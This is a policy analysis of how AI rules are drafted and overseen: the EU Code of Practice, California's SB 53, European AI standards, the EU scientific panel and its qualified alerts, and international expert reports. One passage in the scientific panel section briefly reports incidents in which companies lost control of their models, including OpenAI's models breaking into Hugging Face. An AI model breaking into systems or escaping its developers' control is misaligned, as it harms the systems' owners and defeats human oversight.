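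The AI Office justified the workshops on the grounds that providers were the main addressees of the Code. It promised to share the minutes with all participants, and the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) repeated that promise. Drafters do need to ask the people who would carry out a safety measure whether it is feasible. MediaLaws goes too far in claiming that other stakeholders were never invited to a special workshop, or at least ignores the plan in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) for extra sessions with civil society and downstream industry. But that plan came in the last drafting round, after companies had had several workshops.

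All of this proves unequal access, but influence is harder to prove. The companies did not get their way on external evaluation. They may have had more success on whistleblower protections, which disappeared between the third draft and the final text, the same period in which participants complained that they could no longer see what was happening. US government representatives were also trying to influence the discussions. If the chairs had published a short explanation of each major change, including which comments had persuaded them, outsiders could now tell lobbying from a good argument.

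Copyright holders, who wanted to limit how AI companies train models on books, music and journalism, complained more about the result than the procedure. According to Torchio and Goodger, the third draft contained significant concessions to model providers, and the final measures apply essentially to material that companies collect by crawling the web. Those measures barely cover data that a company obtains from its own users or from live data feeds. Industry was unhappy too. Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that the heads of leading European companies asked for a two-year pause, and that Google signed while warning that the Code could slow AI development in Europe. Each side had good reason to complain whatever the drafters wrote, so complaints from both do not show that the drafters struck the right balance.

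### Policy choices in a technical text

Expert drafting works best when the open questions are technical, such as how many attempts a tester should give a model, but many of the questions here were not technical. Soder and Prović, who favour expert-led drafting over traditional standard-setting, acknowledge that deciding what counts as a systemic risk is a normative question.

The drafters left the hardest of these choices to the companies. According to Verfassungsblog, each signatory decides whether a risk is acceptable using criteria it has set for itself in advance. Suppose one company accepts a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of contributing to a mass-casualty attack and another accepts no more than 1 in 100,000. Both could follow the same procedure and document it equally well, but the first company's limit would allow a hundred times more risk to the public. The drafters could defend this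 because they had neither the evidence nor the mandate to choose a limit for 450 million people. But not setting a limit was also a policy choice, and the AI Office must now decide case by case whether a company's limit is good enough.

Kutterer and Karathanasis instead find the hidden choices in the Commission's discretion. The Commission can give a code "general validity" throughout the EU, but the Act does not define the term. On one reading, general validity would make a voluntary code binding even on companies that refused to sign it. Kutterer spent 15 years at Microsoft, and the paper is somewhat sympathetic to protecting companies that volunteer to do more than the law requires. But it is right on the legal point that companies were negotiating a "voluntary" code without knowing whether it would stay voluntary.

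Defenders of the process rely on the published drafts, the rounds of comment and the final approval by public bodies. The first two are achievements, because few technical rules receive this much public scrutiny before they take effect. Chatham House calls the process transparent and inclusive, but also suggests that the AI Office publish a frank report on what went wrong. The final approval is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The Commission published its favourable opinion on 1 August 2025, one day before the duties began to apply. If it had found the Code inadequate, it could have written common rules itself, but only with a small staff and after the duties had begun to apply. MediaLaws adds that the opinion largely avoids the complaints about procedure. There is also a separate question of whether EU law allows the Commission to delegate this much.

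### Signatures and enforcement

About 26 companies signed the Code at the start, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). By September 2026, the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had 21 names, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Signatories may withdraw at any time, and several small organisations on an April copy of the list, including Accexible and the Cyber Institute, were no longer on it. Meta refused to sign from the start. The big Chinese developers, such as Z.ai, are not on the list either, so the Code does not cover the makers of many of the strongest models that anyone can download.

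The Act reserves the presumption of compliance for harmonised standards, which may later replace the Code. A signatory can use the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the AI Office can still conclude that the company has broken the law. MediaLaws incorrectly states that signing the Code gives a company this presumption.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the Office will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code. A company that has not signed must report its own measures and is expected to explain how they meet the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code point by point. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Commission can take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. Although Meta did not sign, the Office is therefore still likely to measure what it does against the text the 13 experts wrote.

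For the first year, the Office was lenient with signatories that had not yet fully implemented the Code. This leniency ended when the Office's powers began in August 2026. According to Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers, the first formal requests showed that the Office expected companies to have signed the Code or complied with its three chapters in another way. Makers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. Daws (2026) reports in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had already explained in July how its safety, security and transparency work matches the Code.

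The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to apply the Code consistently. Companies and the regulator discuss the text's meaning there, but neither civil society nor the original drafters are entitled to a seat. Interpreting the Code has already become a separate task from drafting it. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. Although the Code is a voluntary text by 13 experts, the paper interprets it much as lawyers interpret statutes, using the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding law and the purpose. It ends with a detailed checklist for dividing up four responsibilities: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance.

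The Office still depends heavily on what companies tell it. Under the Code, a company has to send its full safety report only when it releases a model, although a dangerous model can do harm inside the company before then. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter in which three nonprofits, several researchers and two members of the European Parliament complain that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check these declarations, for example on computing power and test results. In November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, including how each had changed its risk assessment in response. Officials can compare the answers with the commitments in the Code, which helps more than having only the text of the Act, but they cannot tell from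 the answers alone whether the new assessments are sound.

The Office must review the Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by the summer of 2027. Torchio and Goodger want official rules for drafting such codes before then. The Commission has used much the same procedure for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026.

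### California's working group and SB 53

California also turned to academics, but they were less directly involved in writing legal text. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have made developers of the largest models liable for certain catastrophic harms. He then asked three experts to lead the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. The group published a draft report in March 2025 and took public comments for about three weeks. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, released in June, sets out principles and does not argue for or against any particular bill.

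State senator Scott Wiener, who had written SB 1047, was already working on SB 53, a narrower bill about whistleblowers and public computing. In July he added transparency duties modelled on the report. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

| What the working group favoured | What SB 53 contains |
|---|---|
| Public information about safety practices | Large developers must publish a safety framework, and a report with each new frontier model |
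| Risk assessment by third parties | Large developers must disclose how far they used outside evaluators, but need not hire any |
| Legal protection for independent researchers who test models | Nothing |
| Whistleblower protection, possibly extending beyond employees | Protection for employees who work on serious safety risks |
| Reporting of harmful incidents | Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days |
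| Thresholds that use more than one measure and that the state can update | A computing threshold, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue; a state department reviews the definitions every year |

California's final law kept transparency and incident reporting almost intact but dropped outside assessment. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits, starting several years after the law took effect. The law does protect whistleblowers, whereas the European drafters lost those protections but kept external evaluation.

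Rishi Bommasani and Anka Reuel, two of the 13 European drafters, also helped write the California report. The two processes differed more in their rules on conflicts of interest. Li had publicly criticised SB 1047. She had also co-founded an AI company, World Labs, so a ban on financial interests like the European one might well have excluded her.

The main advantage of California's approach is that anyone can see who made the political decisions. The audit requirement was dropped between two published versions of a bill, and elected legislators then voted on the result. Lobbying may have been the reason, but voters can hold those legislators responsible. The disadvantage is that the law is less detailed. SB 53 requires a company to publish a safety framework but leaves most of the contents to the company, whereas the European drafters specified which risks to assess, when to assess them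 and how to document the work. A state that wants that much detail still has to find someone to write it.

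## Standards bodies and the technical detail of the law

The EU relies on private standards bodies to write the technical detail of its rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps the police. Their committees write harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests and later reviews. Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, a company that follows it gets a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities assume the company meets the matching duty in the AI Act. Most providers of high-risk systems are also allowed to assess their own compliance, so many will probably work from the standard and rarely consult the Act.

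### From "acceptable" risk to a written procedure

Article 9 of the Act requires providers to reduce a high-risk system's dangers to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "acceptable". The Act does not define how much risk is acceptable. In May 2023, before the Act had passed, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to supply the detail. These are private associations of national standards bodies, such as Germany's DIN and France's AFNOR. The current version of the request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), lists ten topics, starting with risk management. In it, the Commission asks for "objectively verifiable criteria" and for methods of checking compliance.

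The work went to Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21), which the two bodies had set up in 2021. Its members disagreed about what "risk" means. The international standards bodies ISO and IEC already had a standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001. An insider quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) said big technology companies pushed for Europe to use it. In that standard, risk means risk to the organisation, so a company could weigh harm to people against lost profit. The European Commission ruled the standard unsuitable for the Act's quality management requirement. The dispute delayed JTC 21's own work on quality management by more than a year.

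*AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from CEN-CENELEC's JTC 21, defines risk as the probability and severity of harm. A provider starts by writing down what its system is for and how people might misuse it. It then lists the hazards, works out how each could hurt someone, and estimates how likely and how serious that would be. It tests the system, adds safeguards, and compares the remaining risk with its criteria for acceptable risk. It repeats these steps for as long as the system is in use.

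The provider sets those criteria itself. They must be objective, but the draft "does not specify acceptable risk levels". Suppose two companies sell software that shortlists job applicants. One decides in advance to accept a gap of 2 percentage points between the shortlisting rates of equally qualified men and women, and the other accepts 10. If 10,000 qualified women apply, the first limit allows the software to pass over 200 women who would have been shortlisted at the men's rate, and the second allows 1,000. Both companies could have followed the risk procedure correctly, although discrimination law still applies to them.

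The drafters took this approach, almost word for word, from ISO 14971, the standard for medical devices. It works tolerably well there because manufacturers have clinical data and outside certifiers examine the riskier devices. AI providers have much less evidence to work from. The drafters could hardly have chosen one number for exam marking, border control and recruitment. Still, legislators left a political question to the standards bodies, which have passed it on to the companies, much as the Code of Practice does.

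A draft must pass several more stages before it has legal effect. JTC 21 finished this one in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission for comments. A 12-week ballot of national standards bodies opened on 7 May 2026, according to ISS's *naSRPS EN 18228:2026* (2026). During this enquiry stage, anyone in a member country can comment without belonging to the national body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Seventeen partner and liaison organisations in JTC 21 can also comment, according to Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. But only the national bodies vote, and a draft needs the support of enough countries with enough of the population. The committee then answers the comments, normally holds a formal vote, and publishes the standard.

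After a standard is published, the European Commission checks it against the Act and decides whether to cite it. The Commission has often paid consultants to do this for other product laws, but for AI it relies on its own staff in the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, its science service. Seven officials follow JTC 21 as observers, five of them from the AI Office's compliance unit. In February 2025 about a dozen officials held a trial review of all the drafts and found problems with their level of detail, scope and how they fitted together. Checking standards is one of the few technical jobs the AI Office has kept in-house, and attending the meetings probably prepares its staff better than reading the finished text would.

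The officials' checklist includes a rule that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices. The officials will struggle to reconcile that rule with a text that lets each company pick its own limit, unless they apply the rule only to the procedure.

### Missed deadlines and a longer timetable

CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, April 2025. On 23 June the Commission gave them until 31 August, and they missed that too, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026. In October 2025 the two bodies adopted a shortcut, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If a draft passes the enquiry, they may skip the formal vote, publish at once and hold the comments for the next edition. This saves months but disadvantages people who first see a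 draft during the enquiry.

The shortcut did not help the draft that was furthest along. The standard on quality management, which covers the internal rules and records a provider uses to keep its systems compliant, failed its enquiry vote in January 2026, missing the thresholds for both number of countries and population. It drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), and the committee set aside five days in London to go through the disputed ones. The formal vote closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard's publication on 30 July, although the Parliament's timeline dates it to October. The presumption of conformity starts only when the Commission cites the published standard.

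| Standard | Latest known stage |
|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management | Published in 2026 |
| prEN 18228, risk management | National ballot opened 7 May 2026 |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Enquiry from 7 May 2026; publication planned for January 2027 |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Enquiry from 28 May 2026; publication planned for May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2, accuracy and robustness | On its way to the Commission in February 2026, before the enquiry |
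| prEN 18283 and 18284, bias and datasets | Due at the Commission by 15 June 2026, before the enquiry |

JTC 21 has published 18 standards and has 35 in development, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government website. But many of these, including one on the skills of professional AI ethicists, do not give companies a way to show that they comply with the Act. The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, so the Code of Practice remains the main text for them.

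The EU responded to the delays by postponing the law's deadlines. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the "Digital Omnibus on AI", cites the missing standards as one reason. The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and policing, originally due in August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, move from August 2027 to August 2028. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and mainly give the EU more time.

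Even the new timetable is tight. According to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1*, the logging standard should appear on 30 May 2027. That leaves six months for the Commission to review and cite it and for companies to adapt. The Commission's request expires earlier, on 28 February 2027, so it will presumably need another extension. The cybersecurity standard is due on 12 January, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, only a few weeks before the request expires.

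Delays in a private committee have thus helped to postpone the law. Article 41 of the Act allows the Commission to write "common specifications" itself when standards are late or inadequate. In February 2026 the Commission said that it had no plans to do so but might issue guidance. With its small staff, it would probably have struggled to write the specifications quickly.

### Who sits on the committee

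CEN and CENELEC do not publish JTC 21's membership, and their code of conduct tells participants not to reveal one another's names or employers without consent. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, therefore searched LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added a few it found through other people's posts and conference profiles. Of the 143 people it identified, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55%. Another 23 (16%) came from universities and think tanks, and 13 (9%) from civil society.

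The sample includes only people who advertise their membership. The Commission told the group that more than 200 experts took part, and the group could not confirm every claim of membership it found. It saw no reason to expect a bias in who reports membership online, but that seems too optimistic, since a consultant who sells advice on AI compliance has more to gain from mentioning JTC 21 on LinkedIn than a civil servant does.

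By contrast, the Commission reports that in JTC 21's own survey in spring 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Neither this survey nor Corporate Europe Observatory's count settles which side has the majority. The categories could explain much of the difference. If the 24 consultants in Corporate Europe Observatory's sample had called themselves independents, and the 29 people outside its four main groups also belonged on the non-industry side, its 55% corporate majority would become a 62% non-industry majority. The survey is also uncertain because 146 of the 195 eligible participants replied. If 74 of the respondents came from outside industry and everyone who did not reply worked for a company, the non-industry share would be 38%.

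Attendance is a poor measure of influence. An officer on one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about 20 people kept track of the work and at most five wrote the text. Another expert described people from seven countries who all supported the same view and had the same line manager. That expert is anonymous, but Camille Dornier, who followed JTC 21 for the European consumer organisation BEUC, had also seen colleagues from one company defend each other's comments from different national seats.

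The national committees matter most at the vote, and companies hold many of the seats on them. Industry held 30 of the 52 seats on the Dutch committee and more than half of those on the French one, where civil society had 4% and academics 18%. In Britain, whose standards body still takes part, two of the committee's 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. A delegation leader has to present the position the national committee agreed on, but can do so with more or less enthusiasm.

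The Commission defends industry's role by arguing that turning legal duties into specifications takes people who know how the systems work, and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. It also rejects conflict-of-interest rules like those for its own expert groups, because they would exclude every company that provides AI systems. This is a good argument for giving companies seats, since an engineer who has run a logging system knows which records are useful after a failure. But the argument does not justify secrecy about members' employers. The Commission admits that it holds no official figures on members' affiliations, so it cannot properly check whether representation is balanced, even though it requires CEN and CENELEC to report on this.

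### What participation costs

The greatest burden on academics and nonprofits is the time the work takes. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC described gathering her organisation's feedback and attending meetings as a full-time job. One nonprofit expert waited nine months for access to the documents. In the first quarter of 2026, JTC 21 scheduled a three-day workshop in Delft on bias and datasets, the five days in London on quality management, and a three-day online plenary. Attending all three took 11 working days, not counting the reading. The Delft and London meetings allowed remote attendance, but experts who attend in person usually pay for their own travel and hotels. University researchers also get little academic credit for the work, because they cannot publish confidential drafts.

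The EU pays four organisations to represent groups that would otherwise struggle to take part in standard-setting. On average, it gives €1.65 million a year to Small Business Standards (small companies), €1.37 million to ANEC (consumers), €833,000 to ECOS (environmental groups) and €366,000 to ETUC (workers). These sums cover all European standardisation, from machinery to toys. At the €150,000 per specialist assumed earlier for testing contracts, ETUC's grant would pay for about two and a half people to cover every subject that affects workers.

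The funding gives these organisations some influence. Small Business Standards chairs the working group responsible for risk management and quality management, ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC leads a task group on inclusiveness. Several nonprofits also take part, including Algorithm Audit, one of the AI Office's Lot 5 contractors. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked about leaving fundamental rights issues to private bodies, the European Commission (2025) replied that experts in these rights were participating "much more" than for other product safety rules. But none of the four funded organisations has a vote, so they have to persuade the working groups or lobby the national bodies one by one.

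### Two court rulings on private standards

CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, but the EU Court of Justice ruled in *James Elliott Construction* (2016) that harmonised standards form part of EU law. An Irish builder had sued a supplier over crushed stone that cracked the floors of a Dublin youth centre, and the Irish Supreme Court asked whether the EU court could interpret the European standard for such stone. The EU court ruled that it could, because the Commission requests the standard, monitors its preparation and gives it legal effect by publishing its reference in the Official Journal. The Commission has since tightened its reviews and now cites standards in the part of the Journal reserved for legislation.

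If standards are law, people need to be able to read them, but standards bodies earn money by selling copies. Two nonprofits, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, asked the Commission for four standards, mostly on toy safety, and it refused in order to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice annulled the refusal and found an overriding public interest in disclosure. Anyone can now use the EU's access-to-documents rules to request harmonised standards, although the judgment did not abolish copyright in them.

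The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It holds that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts, minutes and membership lists can stay confidential. DIN (2026) was selling copies of the draft risk management standard from €173.40 while it collected comments from the German public that autumn. Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, pointed out in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, that the Court had not decided whether the public also had a right to minutes and participant lists.

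Anjinho's inquiry, which followed a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, ended on 25 November 2026. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of the standards meaningful, but she encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. On the Commission's reading, the public gains its right of access when the text is hardest to change, although the names and minutes would be much more useful during the drafting.

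### NIST's voluntary drafts

In the United States, NIST, the agency that houses the federal AI testing centre, writes voluntary AI guidance for companies. In February 2024 it launched a consortium of more than 200 companies, universities and nonprofits. Members sign research agreements of the kind OpenMined later signed, and contribute expertise, tools or data without payment from NIST. A separate public working group of about 2,500 people contributed to NIST's *Generative AI Profile* of July 2024, which describes 12 risks and suggests some 200 actions to manage them. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published their own supplement to NIST's general risk framework in 2023, with detailed advice for developers of general-purpose models.

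In March 2025 NIST began to write "zero drafts", early versions of standards that it plans to hand to private standards bodies. The first topics were how to document models and datasets, and how to test AI systems. NIST staff collect suggestions, write the text and publish outlines for comment. An academic can contribute by email, without joining a committee or paying a fee. This reverses the order used in Europe, where private experts write the text and officials judge it at the end. Because private committees finish the NIST drafts, academics who want to defend their contributions still have to take on committee work later, when companies can rewrite the text.

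NIST also publishes guidance on evaluations. A January 2026 draft on automated benchmark tests of language models covers how to choose a test that fits the question, run it and report the uncertainty in the result. An official could use the draft to find weaknesses in a contractor's report, even though no law requires the contractor to follow the guidance.

A voluntary document can acquire legal force when a statute refers to it. California's SB 53 requires large developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards into their safety frameworks. Under a Texas AI law that took effect in January 2026, a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review has a defence if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's *Generative AI Profile* or another recognised framework. In July 2025 the White House told NIST to remove references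 to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general risk framework, on which the profile builds. If NIST revises the profile as well, the terms of the Texas defence will change without a vote by the state legislature.

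## Expert panels, scientific reports and seconded staff

The AI Act gives the AI Office a standing group of scientific advisers as well as contractors and standards committees. Under Article 68, a panel of 60 independent experts advises the Office on general-purpose models and can formally warn it about a dangerous one. Members serve in a personal capacity for two-year terms, which the European Commission can renew. The Commission announced the members in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (1 June 2026). On the same day it appointed an Advisory Forum, through which companies, academics and civil society give broader advice.

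### Membership of the EU panel

The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) required applicants to have a PhD or equivalent experience, and expertise in at least one of eight areas. The areas range from model evaluation and cyber offence to measuring the computing power used in training. Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission appointed the panel eight and a half months later.

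*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) also reserves at least four-fifths of the seats for nationals of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, and allows no more than three members from any of these countries. On the European Commission's list, 11 of the 60 members come from elsewhere, one fewer than the maximum. The three-member limit probably helps small member states trust the panel, but it excludes a fourth strong candidate from France or Germany.

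The field is small, so the same people often hold several roles. Five panel members are current or former researchers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, according to the university. One of them, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, chairs the panel. Four members (Markus Anderljung, Yoshua Bengio, Céline Castets-Renard and Matthias Samwald) helped draft the Code of Practice. Alessandro Abate, the AI Office's lead scientific adviser, is also a member, so some of the Office's outside advice comes from someone who already works for it.

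Members may not be employed by an AI provider during their term. The ban on contracts is less clear, because the call for applications ruled out any contractual relationship with a provider, whereas the regulation refers to relationships "which could affect their independence". The difference matters for members such as Marius Hobbhahn, who founded Apollo Research, which has tested OpenAI's models before release. No rule bars members from also working for the Commission. Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, the AI Office's lead contractor for weapons tests.

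Each applicant fills in a declaration covering the past five years. Applicants list their jobs, consultancy, board seats, research support, and any testimony or advocacy on AI. They also list patents, the interests of close relatives, and current shareholdings worth more than €10,000 or carrying more than 5% of the votes in a company. They must declare support from nonprofits as well as companies, even if the money went to their research institution.

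Commission officials decide whether a declared interest amounts to a conflict, and they can reject the applicant or exclude the person from particular meetings, drafts and votes. The Commission publishes members' declarations and CVs, so outsiders can partly check these decisions. The rule on shareholdings is more lenient than the one for the Code's drafters, who were required to have no financial interests. A stricter rule would have been reasonable, since an expert can sell shares more easily than leave a job.

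### Pay and tasks

The Commission pays panel members only when they act as rapporteur (the person who leads a task) or contributor on a task the AI Office requested. Other members can claim travel expenses. Because members are not paid for investigating a model on their own initiative, the Office's choice of which tasks to request will probably shape much of what the panel studies.

The panel's tasks include helping to develop evaluation methods and advising on which models carry systemic risk. Before the Commission appoints a member to evaluate a company's model, it must check that this would not compromise the member's other panel work. National authorities can also ask for help. The AI Office decides on requests within two weeks, and the country may have to pay the expert at the Commission's rate, according to the amended Article 69 on ai-act-law.eu. This could be particularly useful to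 a small country that only occasionally needs a specialist in attacks on language models.

The panel cannot replace permanent staff. The AI Office has more than 140 employees, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If all 60 panel members gave two days a month, they would provide 1,440 working days a year, about as many as six or seven full-time officials. Even two days a month may be optimistic, since the work is unpaid and most members already have demanding jobs.

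### How a qualified alert works

The panel's strongest tool is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office about a particular model. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can issue one if it has "reason to suspect" that the model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or that it meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the law presumes a model meets those conditions if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, and that the Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact.

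Suspicion is a low standard, and the panel does not have to test the model itself. Suppose two members read a credible study in which a new downloadable model helps beginners plan a cyber-attack on hospitals. The alert would proceed as follows:

1. The two members draft the alert, which they can do without permission from the AI Office. They must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and give their reasons. They can add evidence they have gathered themselves.
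2. The panel votes. A simple majority of all members is necessary, so at least 31 of the 60 must agree. The panel may adopt a "silence procedure" for its votes, under which a member who does not object counts as agreeing.
3. The panel sends the alert through a secure channel provided by the AI Office. It can later correct or withdraw it.
4. The AI Office has two weeks to process a complete alert. If it asks for more information, the alert does not count as complete until the panel has supplied it.
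5. The Office either closes the alert or informs the AI Board and uses its enforcement powers. If it acts, a rapporteur and two contributors from the panel advise it.

The Office must consider an alert but does not have to act on it. The European Commission's regulation does not require the Office to explain why it closed an alert, although the Office must give reasons when it refuses the panel's request for a company's documents. Requiring an explanation would add little burden and make it harder for the Office to dismiss an inconvenient warning.

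Getting those documents is also difficult. Only an appointed rapporteur can request them, with the backing of at least a third of the panel, or 20 members. The AI Office then decides whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees and the company supplies them, only the rapporteur and the contributors may read them. If such documents formed the main evidence for an alert, at least 28 of the 31 members voting for it would have to trust three colleagues' description of them. Restricting access protects trade secrets, but it weakens a vote that should show a majority of scientists found the evidence convincing.

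Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap*, reported that the Commission would rely on these alerts to monitor AI models between August 2025 and August 2026, before it had its full powers. The Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten months of that period.

The panel had not published any alerts by the start of December 2026. On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which companies lost control of their models, more than two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

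The panel may be active even though it has issued no alerts, because the AI Office can now open an investigation without one and a member who knows the officials can call them. An alert is more useful when officials hesitate, because it puts a majority of the panel on record. The panel met in person for the first time on 23 November, when it was still deciding what its first work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control should cover.

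### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* serves governments that want to know what scientists agree on about AI, rather than get advice on a particular company. Governments commissioned it at the Bletchley Park summit in Britain in November 2023. An interim edition appeared in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026. The report summarises research on what AI can do, which risks it creates and how well safeguards work, but does not recommend policies.

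A British minister appointed Bengio as chair and extended his appointment for the 2026 edition. According to DSIT, he sets the final scope, chooses the writers and senior advisers, manages the drafting and reviews the text. He also convenes an advisory panel of experts nominated by some 30 countries and several international organisations. The panel comments on drafts, but the independent writers decide what the report contains. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat.

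Bengio also founded Mila, the institute that received DSIT's £720,000 contract to employ the writers. DSIT awarded the contract without a competition. In its notice of 23 April 2025, it gave as legal grounds that only one supplier was technically suitable and that the work continued an earlier service. DSIT argued that the writers had to be accountable to Bengio and that employing them through his institute created a direct link. It added that Mila had the specialist knowledge to find the right people.

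The first argument is partly circular, because a minister chose the chair and DSIT then used that choice to rule out every institute but the chair's own. Still, changing the contractor between editions could have delayed work by months, and a writing team that answers to two bosses tends to work badly. The arrangement's weakness is that one scientist selects the writers and reviews their work, and an institute he founded pays them. DSIT said it had prepared a conflicts assessment but did not publish the findings in the notice.

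The contract was due to run from 3 June 2025 to 31 March 2026, according to DSIT's award notice, about two and a half weeks later than originally planned. £720,000 seems low for a review of a whole scientific field. If a full-time specialist costs £120,000 a year with overheads, it would pay for about seven people over ten months. More than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, so most must have worked part-time or with other funding.

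Governments approve the summary of each major report from the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, line by line. This makes it hard for them to disown the findings later, but it slows the work and can weaken the wording. The AI report's conclusions can follow the evidence without such negotiations, but no government has to accept them.

The international report has influenced regulation, mostly indirectly. The California working group whose findings shaped SB 53 cited it and used its division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Regulators can also use the report to check whether a company's claim, such as one about the reliability of a safeguard, fits the published research. The report is of little use for deciding a case, because that requires evidence about a particular model, and a review written over several months will miss the newest models.

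### The UN's scientific panel

The UN General Assembly set up a second international body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, by Resolution 79/325 in August 2025. The Assembly appointed its 40 members in early 2026 on the Secretary-General's recommendation, over American opposition. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel covers only non-military AI and produces an annual summary of the evidence. It also briefs the Assembly up to twice a year, according to the United Nations.

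| | EU scientific panel | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the experts | The Commission, from applicants | A British minister appoints the chair, who selects the writers | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
| Number of experts | 60 | More than 100 contributors to the 2026 edition | 40 |
| Main output | Advice to the AI Office, and qualified alerts | A review of the evidence | An annual report and briefings |
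| Right to companies' confidential documents | Only through the AI Office | None | None |

The UN panel can claim the broadest political mandate because the General Assembly, where every country has a vote, appointed it. That matters to governments that had little say in the British-led report. But the Assembly chose members partly for geographical balance, and the panel cannot make any company or government act. In June 2026 EU diplomats told the panel's co-chairs that they looked forward to its first report, according to *EU Statement* (2026) from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

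The UN panel's co-chairs are Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who shared the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report and sits on the EU panel. He is one of the most cited computer scientists in the world, so each appointment makes sense on its own. But a government should not treat agreement among the three bodies as three independent confirmations.

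### Borrowing staff from universities and nonprofits

Advisers meet a few times a year, but much of a regulator's work is daily. Governments therefore also borrow experts, who do an official's job for months or years and then usually return to their old employer.

In the United States, the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state and local governments, and certain nonprofits, but not from commercial companies. An assignment can last up to two years, and the agency can extend it by two more. The expert must normally have worked for the home organisation for at least 90 days, which discourages groups from hiring people just to lend them out.

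The agency and the home organisation negotiate who pays for a secondment. If a university professor costs $200,000 a year, the agency can reimburse the university for all of it, half of it or none. If it reimburses none, the university or one of its donors bears the cost. Free secondments help a poorly funded body such as the American AI testing centre, but they also give organisations with money an advantage in placing their people.

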